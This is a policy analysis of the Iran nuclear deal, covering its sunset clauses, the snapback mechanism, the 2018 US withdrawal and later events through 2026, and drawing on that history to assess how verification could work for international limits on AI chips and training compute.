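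The stock of enriched uranium would still have been capped at 300 kilograms in January 2029. When that cap ended two years later, breakout time would have fallen much further. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* estimated how far, in four steps:

1. It took four weeks as the danger point, on the view that governments could not confront Iran and reverse a breakout any faster than that.
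2. It worked backwards from US statements about the interim deal, when Iran had about 9,000 centrifuges running and plenty of low-enriched uranium. To break out in four weeks, Iran would need the equivalent of about 30,000 IR-1s and 1,800 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent.
3. From the end of year eight, Iran could make 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year. At five and 17 times the output of an IR-1, these would add the equivalent of 4,400 IR-1s a year, or 35,200 by year 16.
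4. When the stock cap ended after year 15, Iran could produce at least 1,500 kilograms in a year, bringing its stock to 1,800.

On this basis, Iran's breakout time would fall from about ten weeks in year 13 to less than three weeks by the end of year 16, without Iran breaking any rule.

Several of these assumptions were generous about Iran's enrichment capacity. The Center used Iran's own claim for the output of the IR-8, which had never enriched uranium, while the institute expected about 13 SWU a year from it in practice. The Center also wrote before the enrichment plan became public and counted every advanced machine as installed, but the plan allowed only one cascade of each model up to year 13. Three weeks is therefore better read as a worst case than as a forecast. Breakout time was still clearly going to shorten, and the institute reported that Iran wanted to reach 100,000 SWU a year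 after year 13.

The Center also calculated that if Iran's stock stayed at 300 kilograms, Iran would need the equivalent of 65,000 IR-1s to break out in four weeks, and would not have them until year 22. By that estimate, keeping the stock cap would have delayed the danger point by six years. The cap was also easy to check, and Iran could still have run a civilian enrichment plant by selling or diluting the excess.

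In April 2015, President Obama told the US public radio network NPR that a "more relevant fear" was that in years 13 to 15 of the deal Iran would have advanced centrifuges and breakout times would have "shrunk almost down to zero". The State Department said that he was describing a future without a deal, according to The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back 'near-zero' Iran breakout time comment* (2015). The transcript in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015) does not support that reading. The interviewer had asked about the deal expiring, and Obama went on to say that the United States was "purchasing" 13 to 15 years in which breakout would take at least a year.

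That August, Obama said that after 15 years breakout time would return "roughly" to its level at the time, "a matter of months". Michigan Public's *Obama* (2015) includes both remarks. The published estimates suggest that the August figure was about right for years 13 to 15, and the April figure for the years after the stock cap ended.

These estimates also don't account for what engineers learn over time, which reduces the delay a limit provides if it is applied later. In May 2025 David Albright, the institute's president, estimated that Iran could break out in as little as four and a half months even if the 2015 limits came back, according to Iran International. By then Iran had installed more powerful centrifuges and gained experience. Albright concluded that a new deal should require Iran to destroy machines instead of storing them.

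### The case for dates

Richard Nephew, a former State Department official, defended sunset clauses in Brookings' *False flag*, written in March 2015 during the talks. He started from the premise that Iran would never agree to be "a second-class NPT citizen forever". Iran had made clear for years that it would accept only temporary restrictions, and years of sanctions had not changed its position. This is probably right, but it shows only that the limits had to end somehow, not that they had to end on a set date.

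Nephew then argued that dates are normal in arms control, and gave these examples:

- The Moscow Treaty of 2002 between the United States and Russia ran for ten years.
- The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) was to last 15 years and then expired.
- The NPT itself had a term of 25 years until its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.
- The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States that lasts 30 years.

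Congress also puts dates in its own laws, including the Iran Sanctions Act, which it had renewed several times.

These examples show that expiry dates are an accepted practice, but they are less useful for predicting what happens when a date arrives, because that depends on who can renew. Congress could renew the Iran Sanctions Act on its own. Washington and Moscow each wanted to limit the other's arsenal, so both had a reason to extend their treaty. The JCPOA's nuclear limits applied only to Iran, and none could continue past its date without Iran's consent. Ministers were to meet every two years and decide by consensus, but the deal had no procedure for extending a limit.

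Defenders of the deal also pointed to protections that would outlast the expiry dates. Jeffrey Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, wrote that the deal "does not have a single sunset". Iran would still be a party to the NPT, the ban on weapons research would still apply, and the IAEA would keep its wider access under the Additional Protocol. Nephew added that other governments could still respond to a move towards a bomb, including with force. He thought the key question was when inspectors could verify what Iran was doing, rather than when anyone could trust it.

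Those permanent measures would help inspectors detect cheating but would not slow it down. A government that learns of a breakout in its second week has most of the year to respond if breakout takes a year, but less than two weeks if it takes three weeks. The most valuable permanent measure, the Additional Protocol, was also uncertain because Iran's parliament still had to ratify it.

For the years after the limits expire, Lewis suggested that the United States work to make the JCPOA's stronger inspection methods standard for every country with a nuclear energy programme. Iran would then be treated like those other countries, as promised, but under stricter rules than the current standard. This avoids asking Iran to accept special status, though it would need the agreement of many states that had done nothing wrong. Something similar might work for AI, with permanent inspection rules for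 all large developers replacing a temporary cap.

The defenders' last argument was that the alternative was worse. Paul Pillar, who spent 28 years in US intelligence, made this argument in *Iran and the Nuclear Sunset Clauses* while President Trump was threatening to withdraw. He pointed out that if the United States killed the deal, Iran would be free of the restrictions at once instead of in ten or 15 years. This is a very strong argument against withdrawal but a weaker defence of the particular dates, because the negotiators could have tried for longer periods or a different kind of ending in 2015. It is unknown whether Iran would have accepted either.

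Pillar also thought critics cared too much about wording. He argued that states keep agreements while they see them as in their interest, so the "fine print in a sunset clause" would not decide whether the limits lasted. He was partly right, since the United States left a deal that had no exit date for it. But the wording decides which side has to ask for a change and which can wait. From January 2031 Iran could have refused any extension and kept everything it had gained.

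### The case against dates

Critics argued that an expiry date arrives whatever a country has done. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress in March 2015 that a decade was "a blink of an eye in the life of a nation". When the parties concluded the deal that July, he said they had gambled that Iran's government would change in ten years "while removing any incentive for it to do so", as quoted in The Forward's *Israel May Huff and Puff Over Nuclear Deal*. Mark Dubowitz, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank opposed to the deal, argued that it rewarded patience, because a government that wanted a bomb could keep every rule, collect the sanctions relief and end up with a large, legal enrichment industry.

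The Trump administration made the same point in 2017, when Secretary of State Rex Tillerson said that one could "almost set the countdown clock" to Iran's resuming its nuclear weapons work (Davenport 2017, *Iran Nuclear Deal 'Sunset' Gets Scrutiny*). Davenport found this misleading because it suggested a single expiry date and ignored the permanent provisions. But the critics were right on the central issue, that nothing Iran did at home or abroad would have changed the date on which it could hold more uranium, unless it broke the deal badly enough for the other parties to end it.

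Defenders made three replies. Pillar thought it implausible that a government set on a bomb would begin by dismantling much of its programme and admitting the most intrusive inspectors in the world. Obama replied that the deal did not depend on Iran changing, because if Iran was just as hostile after 15 years, a future president would have the same options and know much more about its programme. Netanyahu had told Congress that, rather than expire on set dates, the restrictions should stay until Iran stopped attacking its neighbours, supporting terrorism and threatening to destroy Israel. Nephew thought this amounted to asking Iran's government to promise regime change, which no negotiation could deliver.

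Pillar's reply does not fully meet the objection, because the dates could be dangerous even if Iran was not planning a bomb in 2015. A later government could inherit the capacity and make its own decision. Obama's reply is better, but it does not address the fact that warning time would get shorter, when the deal was designed to lengthen it. Nephew's reply is convincing about Netanyahu's particular conditions, because inspectors cannot certify that a state has given up its foreign policy, and Iran would not have signed a deal with those conditions.

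Netanyahu's proposal was nonetheless a condition, and so was an idea that the United States and its partners had put to Iran years earlier.

### Ending the limits on a finding instead

Nephew traces the idea of ending the restrictions to the Bush administration. In June 2006 the powers offered Iran a long-term agreement under which it would stop enriching. The parties would review the moratorium once the IAEA had confirmed that all its outstanding questions were resolved, including any about military work, and that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. In May 2008 the powers offered to treat Iran like any other NPT member "once international confidence in the exclusively peaceful nature of Iran's nuclear programme is restored".

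The interim deal of November 2013 repeated the promise of equal treatment, and Nephew cites this as evidence that Obama was following an established policy. But Iran would now receive equal treatment after it had carried out the final agreement "for its full duration", rather than after the finding that the earlier offers had required. Beasley and Mehvar (2024), in *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security*, describe a wider shift under Obama, from never allowing Iran to enrich to allowing enrichment on a managed timeline.

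The earlier offers would also have required Iran to stop enriching altogether, and Iran had not accepted them. Its response therefore doesn't show whether it would have accepted a finding as the trigger if it could have kept enriching in the meantime.

In the JCPOA, the IAEA's broader conclusion could only bring forward some sanctions relief. It would have been the obvious condition for lifting the caps on centrifuges and uranium. Requiring it would have met the critics' main complaint, because Iran could not have ended the caps by waiting. Iran would also have had a lasting reason to answer inspectors' questions.

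When the United States withdrew in May 2018, Iran probably still had years to wait, though it is hard to be more exact. The IAEA has usually needed five to seven years for complex programmes, and inspectors had been using the Additional Protocol in Iran for only 28 months. Iran had not ratified the protocol, and the Bipartisan Policy Center (2019) judged that the IAEA's December 2015 assessment had left the questions about past weapons work "largely unresolved".

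Iran had good reason to dislike such a condition. If the IAEA never reached the conclusion, the limits would never end, leaving Iran with the permanent special status it had refused. Many states with much simpler programmes have waited a long time for it. The IAEA also has to draw the conclusion again each year, so the parties would have needed a rule for what happened if it later did not.

A broader conclusion would also not have resolved one of the critics' worries, because it covers only what a country is doing now. It would not lengthen breakout time for a state with tens of thousands of modern centrifuges, or show what a future government might decide. Other states with enrichment plants hold the conclusion, but their neighbours worry less mainly because they trust those governments. For Iran, the parties might have needed both a finding about its conduct and some lasting cap on its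 stock.

In *An Israeli point of view*, first published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Setter and Lifshitz (2025) proposed a version that deals with part of this problem. Setter, a retired Israeli brigadier general, headed the Iran division of Israel's military intelligence during the 2014–2015 talks, and Lifshitz has led research teams in the Israeli military. They call the JCPOA's expiry dates a "fundamental" flaw because Iran received permanent benefits for temporary concessions.

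They suggest a much longer agreement or, failing that, a ten-year one that Iran could renew. Iran would keep its sanctions relief only as long as it kept the limits, so it would have to renew them every ten years or lose the relief. To make the relief permanent, Iran would have to give the IAEA what it needed to reach the broader conclusion and settle every open question about military work. The nuclear limits would presumably end then too, though the two do not spell this out.

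The advantage of this design over a bare condition is that Iran could go on renewing and trading even if the finding never came. It also keeps the link between limits and relief that the 2013 interim deal had and the JCPOA dropped. But temporary relief is worth less. Foreign banks and companies had avoided Iran partly because they feared that sanctions would return, and a renewal date every ten years would give them a specific year to worry about. Ten years is long enough to sell oil, but probably not to develop a gas field.

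Setter and Lifshitz also thought a breakout time of six months would be enough, half of what the JCPOA's negotiators had aimed for. Setter's background makes this notable, since Israel's government had attacked the deal as too weak. Setter and Lifshitz cared more about how long the limits lasted than how tight they were.

### Arguments about dates that nobody had reached

No nuclear limit had expired by May 2018, when the United States left the deal. The first was not due to ease until January 2024, and by then Iran had been breaking the limits for more than four years. The dates that arrived in 2020, 2023 and 2025 concerned UN and European restrictions on Iran, not Iran's nuclear commitments. Iran never reached the end of a limit it was still keeping. The deal therefore offers no evidence on whether Iran would have expanded as fast as its plan allowed, whether the powers would have made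 concessions to extend the limits, or whether inspections alone would have been enough.

The deal's history contains evidence of how people behave when the end of a limit is years away. Opponents repeated Obama's remark about year 13 for months in 2015, before the deal had taken effect. The institute predicted in 2016 that Iran's plans would raise the risk of conflict, possibly from year nine and certainly by year 13. By September 2017 the expiry dates were among the Trump administration's main complaints, although the first major expiry was more than eight years away and the other parties agreed that there had been "no violations".

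Europe's governments wanted to keep the deal and negotiate the later years separately. President Macron of France agreed with Trump that the deal was "not sufficient" but thought ending it would be a bad option. Iran's foreign minister, Zarif, said that if the Americans wanted an addendum, "there has to be an addendum on everything". Pillar thought it was probably too early for an extension, because neither side would commit to a policy more than ten years ahead. Iran would have wanted something in return, and the powers had already given most of the sanctions relief.

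How much the expiry dates contributed to the American withdrawal is uncertain. Trump also objected to Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, and had opposed the deal as a candidate. Pillar thought most opponents had reasons unrelated to the deal's text and would have found another flaw. But the dates gave them an objection that Iran could not answer by complying, because the limits came closer to expiring each year even if Iran kept to them.

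## How the deal could be reversed, and how it ended

The parties could not change the deal's expiry dates without Iran's agreement, but they could take back sanctions relief in two ways. One was snapback, a procedure for restoring the Security Council's old sanctions that no country could veto. The other applied to US sanctions, most of which the president had only waived and could restore by letting the waivers lapse. The United States did this when it left the deal in 2018. No one used snapback successfully until 2025.

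### Snapback step by step

The main text of the deal and Resolution 2231, with which the UN Security Council endorsed it, set out the procedure between them:

1. A party with a complaint took it to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it unless the members agreed to take longer.
2. If that failed, the complaint could go to foreign ministers, to a three-member advisory board, or to both at once. Each had 15 days, and the board's opinion was not binding.
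3. The Commission had up to five more days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the complainant was still not satisfied and considered the problem "significant non-performance", it could stop keeping some or all of its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.
5. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member had proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to.
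6. If the Council did not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions would apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

The full process took 65 days, 35 before the notice and 30 after it. It would restore six of the seven resolutions that the Council had ended in January 2016. The seventh had only extended the mandate of the experts who monitored the others.

The vote in step 5 reverses the usual effect of a veto. A Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Before 2015, imposing sanctions on Iran required a resolution, so Russia or China alone could block them. Under snapback, keeping the relief required one. Britain, for example, could complain, veto that resolution and bring the sanctions back, even if the other fourteen members had voted for it.

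The parties did not define "significant non-performance", so the complainant decided whether a breach was serious enough to trigger snapback. Sanctions restored this way would have no expiry date, because snapback would cancel the paragraph that ended the Council's measures after ten years.

Companies got little protection from snapback. The Council promised not to punish business done while the relief was in force, but it protected contracts signed before snapback only if they were also consistent with the old resolutions. A contract that those resolutions forbade apparently had to stop, which gave banks one more reason to avoid long projects in Iran.

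The main weakness of snapback was that using it put both sides' gains at risk. Iran had stated that if sanctions returned "in whole or in part", it would treat this as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments, so a government that used snapback had to expect to lose the nuclear limits as well. The threat was therefore credible against a large breach but nearly useless against a small one, such as Iran's excess heavy water in 2016.

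### Recurring deadlines in Washington

A president had to renew the main sanctions waivers every 120 days and certify the deal to Congress every 90 days. The table shows how often these decisions came due in President Trump's first sixteen months.

| Due | Decision | What Trump did |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2017 | Certification | Certified |
| 17 May 2017 | Waivers | Renewed them |
| 17 July 2017 | Certification | Certified |
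| 14 September 2017 | Waivers | Renewed them |
| 15 October 2017 | Certification | Declined, two days early |
| 12 January 2018 | Waivers | Renewed them, with an ultimatum |
| 12 May 2018 | Waivers | Announced on 8 May that the United States was leaving |

When Trump declined to certify the deal, Congress had 60 days to restore sanctions under a fast procedure. It did not, so the sanctions relief continued. Trump could have ended the relief on his own by letting a waiver lapse.

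Congress had written the certification as a check on a president who might overlook Iranian cheating, but it ended up requiring Trump, who had called the deal a disaster, to endorse it publicly every three months.

### The withdrawal of May 2018

In January 2018 Trump said he was renewing the waivers for the last time unless European governments agreed to repair the deal. He wanted immediate access for inspectors to any site they asked to see, nuclear limits that never expired, and sanctions on Iran's long-range missiles. American and European diplomats negotiated until early May. They reportedly came close to agreeing on missiles and inspections but got stuck on the expiry dates.

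On 8 May Trump announced that the United States would leave and restore all the sanctions it had lifted. He gave several reasons, which do not all stand up equally well against the record:

- **The limits would expire.** This was true of most of them.
- **The deal did not cover missiles or Iran's armed allies abroad.** This was also true. The negotiators had left both out so that they could settle the nuclear question.
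- **Inspectors could not see military sites.** The deal had a procedure for this, but it was apparently still untested.
- **Iran had lied about wanting a bomb.** Trump called the idea of a purely peaceful programme "a giant fiction" and cited an archive of documents that Israel had taken from Tehran and made public a week earlier.

The archive mostly concerned work before the end of 2003, which the IAEA had already described in its December 2015 assessment. It added much detail and made Iran's 2015 denials look worse. A government that has given up a weapons project has no obvious need to keep the files. But the archive did not show that Iran was breaking the deal.

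Iran was keeping to the limits, and Trump did not base his decision on any breach of them. In April, Mike Pompeo, then the nominee for secretary of state, had told senators that he had seen no evidence of non-compliance. The United States left without using the complaints procedure. It had no complaint about Iran's centrifuges or uranium to take to the Joint Commission, and the Commission had no power to rewrite the deal.

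The Treasury gave foreign companies 90 days to end some kinds of business with Iran and 180 days to end the rest, including oil purchases. The last sanctions returned on 5 November 2018. Eight governments got temporary permission to keep buying Iranian oil, but Washington withdrew that permission in May 2019. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.4 million barrels a day in early 2018 to well under 1 million by the middle of 2019.

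The UN and the EU kept their own relief in place throughout. The EU forbade its companies to obey the restored American sanctions, and Britain, France and Germany set up a company, INSTEX, to settle trade with Iran without dollars. Total and most other large European firms left Iran anyway, and INSTEX completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. Iran lost most of the benefit even though two of the three sanctioning authorities had kept their promises, because foreign companies cared more about the American market than about Iran's.

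### Whether the design was to blame

Supporters of the deal argue that different drafting would not have saved it. Trump had campaigned against it before he knew how Iran would behave, and he objected to things the deal never covered. The other parties all wanted to keep it. He also took the United States out of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. The Senate had approved both treaties, and neither depended on waivers, so a stronger legal form would probably not have stopped him.

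But the JCPOA's design made it unusually easy for Trump to leave. Both of those treaties required six months' notice, while the JCPOA required none because the Obama administration had treated it as a set of political commitments rather than a treaty. In March 2015, four months before the parties concluded the deal, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". The negotiators had this warning, so addressing the risk was part of their task.

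Both arguments are partly right. Trump's motive for leaving came from outside the deal, but the deal's design determined how fast he could leave and how much he would lose by doing so. He needed no vote in Congress and no finding by inspectors. He also lost little at first, because Iran had already shipped out its uranium and filled the Arak reactor vessel with concrete, and it could not quickly reverse those steps.

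It is less clear what the negotiators should have done instead. Congress would not have repealed the sanctions laws in 2015. In talks on restoring the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked the Biden administration to guarantee that no later president would leave again, and the administration answered that it could not bind a successor. The talks failed in the autumn of 2022, partly over this guarantee and partly because Iran wanted the IAEA to close an inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites.

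The deal could have included a notice period and longer waivers, within what the statutes allowed. These would have delayed a withdrawal, perhaps until an administration's initial enthusiasm for leaving had faded, but they would not have made the promise of relief binding. More relief from other sources would also have helped, but the parties could not have secured it through the text of the deal. The same limits would apply to an AI agreement that rewarded its members mainly through one government's chip export licences.

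### Iran's breaches from 2019

Iran kept to the nuclear limits for a year after the United States withdrew, while the Europeans tried to replace the lost trade. On 8 May 2019 it announced that it would stop observing the caps on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water, and would go further every 60 days unless it got relief. It cited the paragraphs of the deal that let a party stop meeting some of its commitments when others did not meet theirs.

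The steps came roughly on schedule:

- **July 2019:** Iran exceeded 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and then the 3.67 percent enrichment limit, going to about 4.5 percent.
- **September 2019:** It dropped the limits on centrifuge research.
- **November 2019:** It began enriching at Fordow again.
- **January 2020:** It said it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuge numbers, enrichment or stocks, two days after an American strike killed General Qasem Soleimani.

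Iran presented each breach as reversible, and inspectors confirmed each one, so for some months the breaches were a fairly orderly way of putting pressure on the other parties, but they did not bring back sanctions relief. Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the complaint to the Security Council. The participants could extend the procedure's 15-day time limit by consensus, and the dispute was still open more than five years later.

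Iran's steps away from the deal then got larger. By September 2020 it had about ten times as much enriched uranium as the deal permitted. In January 2021 it returned to 20 percent enrichment. In February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and cut off the IAEA's access to monitoring data. In April, days after sabotage blacked out the Natanz plant, it began enriching to 60 percent, which no civilian programme in Iran needed.

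The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent in mid-June 2025. By the agency's measure, about 42 kilograms at that level is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stock would have been enough for about ten. In July 2024, Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. It had been about a year while both sides were keeping the deal.

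Iran could quickly undo its concessions on enrichment because it had stored most of its centrifuges instead of destroying them. It did not regain a plutonium route, because nobody could restore the Arak reactor vessel. Even on enrichment, Iran took about two years from its first breach to reach 60 percent. Inspectors reported what it was doing during that time, so other governments had the chance to respond. But they had no response that mattered to Iran, because the United States had already used the strongest one, reimposing sanctions, while Iran was complying.

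### The American attempt at snapback in 2020

The UN restrictions on selling arms to Iran were due to end on 18 October 2020. The Trump administration wanted to extend them indefinitely, and on 14 August it put a resolution to the Security Council. Only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted for it. Russia and China voted against it, and the other eleven members abstained.

Six days later Pompeo, by then secretary of state, notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. The United States argued that Resolution 2231 lists it by name among the "JCPOA participants" who may give such notice, and that nobody had amended the list. Opponents argued that the United States had announced in 2018 that it was ceasing to participate.

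The American reading would have let a government break an agreement and then use the remedy that the agreement reserved for parties who kept it, though the wording left some room for that reading. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain, France and Germany, wrote to say that the notice had no effect.

The events that followed showed how much the procedure depended on agreement about who could start it. No member proposed a resolution to continue the relief. The Council's president, Indonesia's ambassador that month, was then supposed to propose one but declined because the members disagreed. On 19 September the United States declared that the sanctions had returned. Almost no other government applied them, the arms restrictions expired on 18 October, and the Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

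### The European snapback of 2025

Britain and the EU made Europe's first reversal without needing the Council, by keeping the sanctions they had promised to lift on Transition Day in 2023. This let Iran and Russia argue later that the Europeans had themselves broken the deal.

Snapback was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Because the procedure takes 30 days, Britain, France and Germany had to give notice by about mid-September. Russia was also due to hold the Security Council's presidency in October, and after 2020 the three countries could not assume that a president opposed to snapback would put the required vote on the agenda.

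A settlement became less likely that summer. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a site at Esfahan. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The three European governments offered to postpone snapback for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They judged that Iran had not done enough, and gave notice of snapback on 28 August.

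This time the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. On 19 September four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27–28 September.

The reversed veto decided the outcome. If the nine countries that opposed the relief had needed to pass a new sanctions resolution, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia and China would have vetoed it.

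Iran, Russia and China reject the result. They argue that the Europeans had forfeited the right to complain by breaking their own commitments, and that the Europeans had not first completed the dispute procedure. The first argument has some force because Europe kept sanctions in place in 2023, although by then Iran had been exceeding the limits for four years. The second is weaker, since the Europeans had opened a dispute in 2020 that nobody resolved. The Europeans also had a much better claim than the United States had in 2020, because they had never left the deal.

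The dispute over Termination Day follows from this one, because it depends on whether the European notice was valid. No further fact about Iran's programme could settle that question.

A year later the disagreement extended to the monitoring of the sanctions. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance. The next day, Russia and China were resisting an attempt to get the Council's sanctions committee working again (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

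On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the mandate of the panel of experts that assists the committee. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* gives the vote as eleven in favour, two against and two abstentions. The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September. Russia's delegation argued that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue in October 2025 and had no basis for meeting on it.

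Snapback allowed sanctions to return without being vetoed, but Russia and China could still veto the ordinary resolution needed to continue the panel that helped enforce them. The drafters could have closed this gap by giving the panel a mandate that lasted as long as the restored sanctions.

### The 2026 war and the June memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. A ceasefire began on 8 April.

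On 18 June the two governments concluded a memorandum of understanding, the Islamabad Memorandum. Its first point, in Arab News' *FULL TEXT* (2026), declares an "immediate and permanent termination of military operations on all fronts". Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, and that the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two sides gave themselves 60 days, until 17 August, to negotiate a final agreement on the nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions.

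Like the interim deal of 2013, the memorandum offered limited relief while talks went on, but the order of steps was different. In 2014 Iran received its money in instalments after inspectors confirmed particular steps. In 2026 the US Treasury acted within four days, issuing a waiver on 22 June that let Iran sell crude oil and petroleum products until 21 August, according to World Oil's *U.S. eases Iran oil sanctions under temporary peace agreement* (2026). Iran could hardly have diluted its uranium in those four days, let alone shown inspectors that it had.

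The waiver promised Iran billions of dollars. In *Analysis-Undoing the 'tangled nest' of Iran sanctions won't be easy or quick*, Shalal and Gardner (2026) warned that turning it into lasting relief could take years because of US law, international measures and the caution of private companies. The same obstacles had held back the benefits of the JCPOA.

The relief lasted about two weeks. The United States revoked the waiver on 7 July after attackers struck three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Gulf Times' *US revokes Iran oil waiver* (2026). IranOilGas Network's *U.S. ends Iran oil sanctions waiver* reports a new deadline of 17 July, which gave buyers ten days to finish their business, compared with 180 in 2018. American forces also launched strikes on Iran. Iran's foreign ministry called the revocation a "clear violation" of Article 10 of the memorandum, according to ANI's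 *Iran Condemns US Revocation of Oil Sanctions Waiver* (2026).

Washington revoked the waiver over shipping, not uranium. The JCPOA's negotiators had deliberately kept the nuclear deal separate from other disputes, and critics had attacked them for it. The memorandum put the war, the strait, the oil and the uranium into one package, so a dispute over any of them could end all the relief. This is only one case, and the two sides had been at war ten weeks before they signed, so combining the issues may not have been the main reason the memorandum failed.

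The 60 days ended on 17 August without an agreement. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump rejects return to June MoU terms, Hormuz tensions escalate*, which summarised Wall Street Journal reporting in late August, Trump had told mediators he was not interested in going back to the June terms. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it would reopen the strait only if he returned to them. The White House was keeping up a naval blockade and had started a new campaign of economic pressure.

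Diplomacy resumed quietly in the autumn. Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, reports that after the Republicans' heavy losses in the midterm elections, Trump indicated that talks might avert another major round of fighting. But the two sides still had no agreement in early December. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi, speaking in Doha on 5 December, described the memorandum as an "available basis" for negotiations. The same day, a Revolutionary Guard naval commander said that the strait remained closed, with five or six ships a day passing through it. Before the war, more than 3,600 ships had passed through each month.

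## Where uranium limits and AI training limits differ

While both sides kept to the JCPOA, inspectors could see what Iran's declared plants were doing, and other governments would have had many months to respond if Iran had tried to build a bomb. Many people who want limits on AI training would like the same protection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that the US treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI training to uranium enrichment because both need an input that is hard to produce and happen at sites that outsiders can detect.

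The argument for borrowing from the Iran deal needs five premises:

1. The dangerous activity depends on a scarce input that inspectors can count.
2. Outsiders can check how much of it a party has and what the party does with it.
3. The parties can put their steps in order, so that one side's confirmed step releases the other's.
4. If a party cheats, the others find out in time to respond.
5. The others can take back the relief they gave.

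Iran's declared plants met these conditions fairly well. The supply of the input is easier to control for AI than it was for Iran, but detecting a breach in time and reversing relief look much harder.

### Counting the chips

One kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent is the same as any other, so inspectors can add up what went into a plant, what came out and what should be left. AI chips, by contrast, are separate objects made by a handful of companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Nobody can currently build a secret factory for these chips.

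Iran made its own centrifuges, so the powers could not stop its enrichment by cutting off a supplier. Most countries could not replace advanced AI chips with ones they made themselves. China is the main exception, since it has its own chip industry, though a less advanced one.

Chips are harder to track than uranium once they leave the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts them with nuclear material, which border detectors can find because it is radioactive. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite US export controls. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think governments could put these checks in place in about a year.

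The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how many chips each party already has. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and has located the data centres that house about 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If each of those chips could do 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, together they would perform about 3.5 × 10^27 operations. That is more than three times the loosest cap on training compute, 10^27, in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A million chips would draw about 1,000 megawatts, too much to hide in one building, but they could be spread across many sites.

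Undeclared chips matter most for a first checklist like the one Iran had to complete before Implementation Day. Suppose an agreement grants its first relief when each country has put 90 percent of its chips under monitoring. A country declares a million chips and places 900,000 in monitored buildings. Inspectors can confirm the 900,000, but if the country really owns 1.3 million, only 69 percent are under monitoring. The IAEA had the same problem with Iran's inventory of centrifuge parts, but that was one item on a long list, and the chip count would be the main item in an AI agreement.

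The parties could keep the first relief small until declarations matched the chip makers' sales records. The problem of hidden chips should also shrink with time. If every new chip goes into a monitored building, a hidden stock cannot grow, and its chips will eventually fail. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would then be needed only when the agreement starts.

### Finding a hidden data centre

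How small a site inspectors must be able to find depends on the cap. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what outsiders could notice if the owner made no effort to hide the site. It also shows a calculation of how long each site would take to reach three possible caps. It measures sites by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work, using the speeds given above.

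| Site (H100 chips) | Power | What outsiders could notice | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large building and power supply | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers unusual for a building of its size | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
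| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A training cap of 10^27 FLOP would be fairly easy to enforce, because only a very large site could break it within a few years. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would require inspectors to find sites that look like ordinary commercial buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban above 10^24 FLOP, which gives a wide safety margin but is much harder to enforce.

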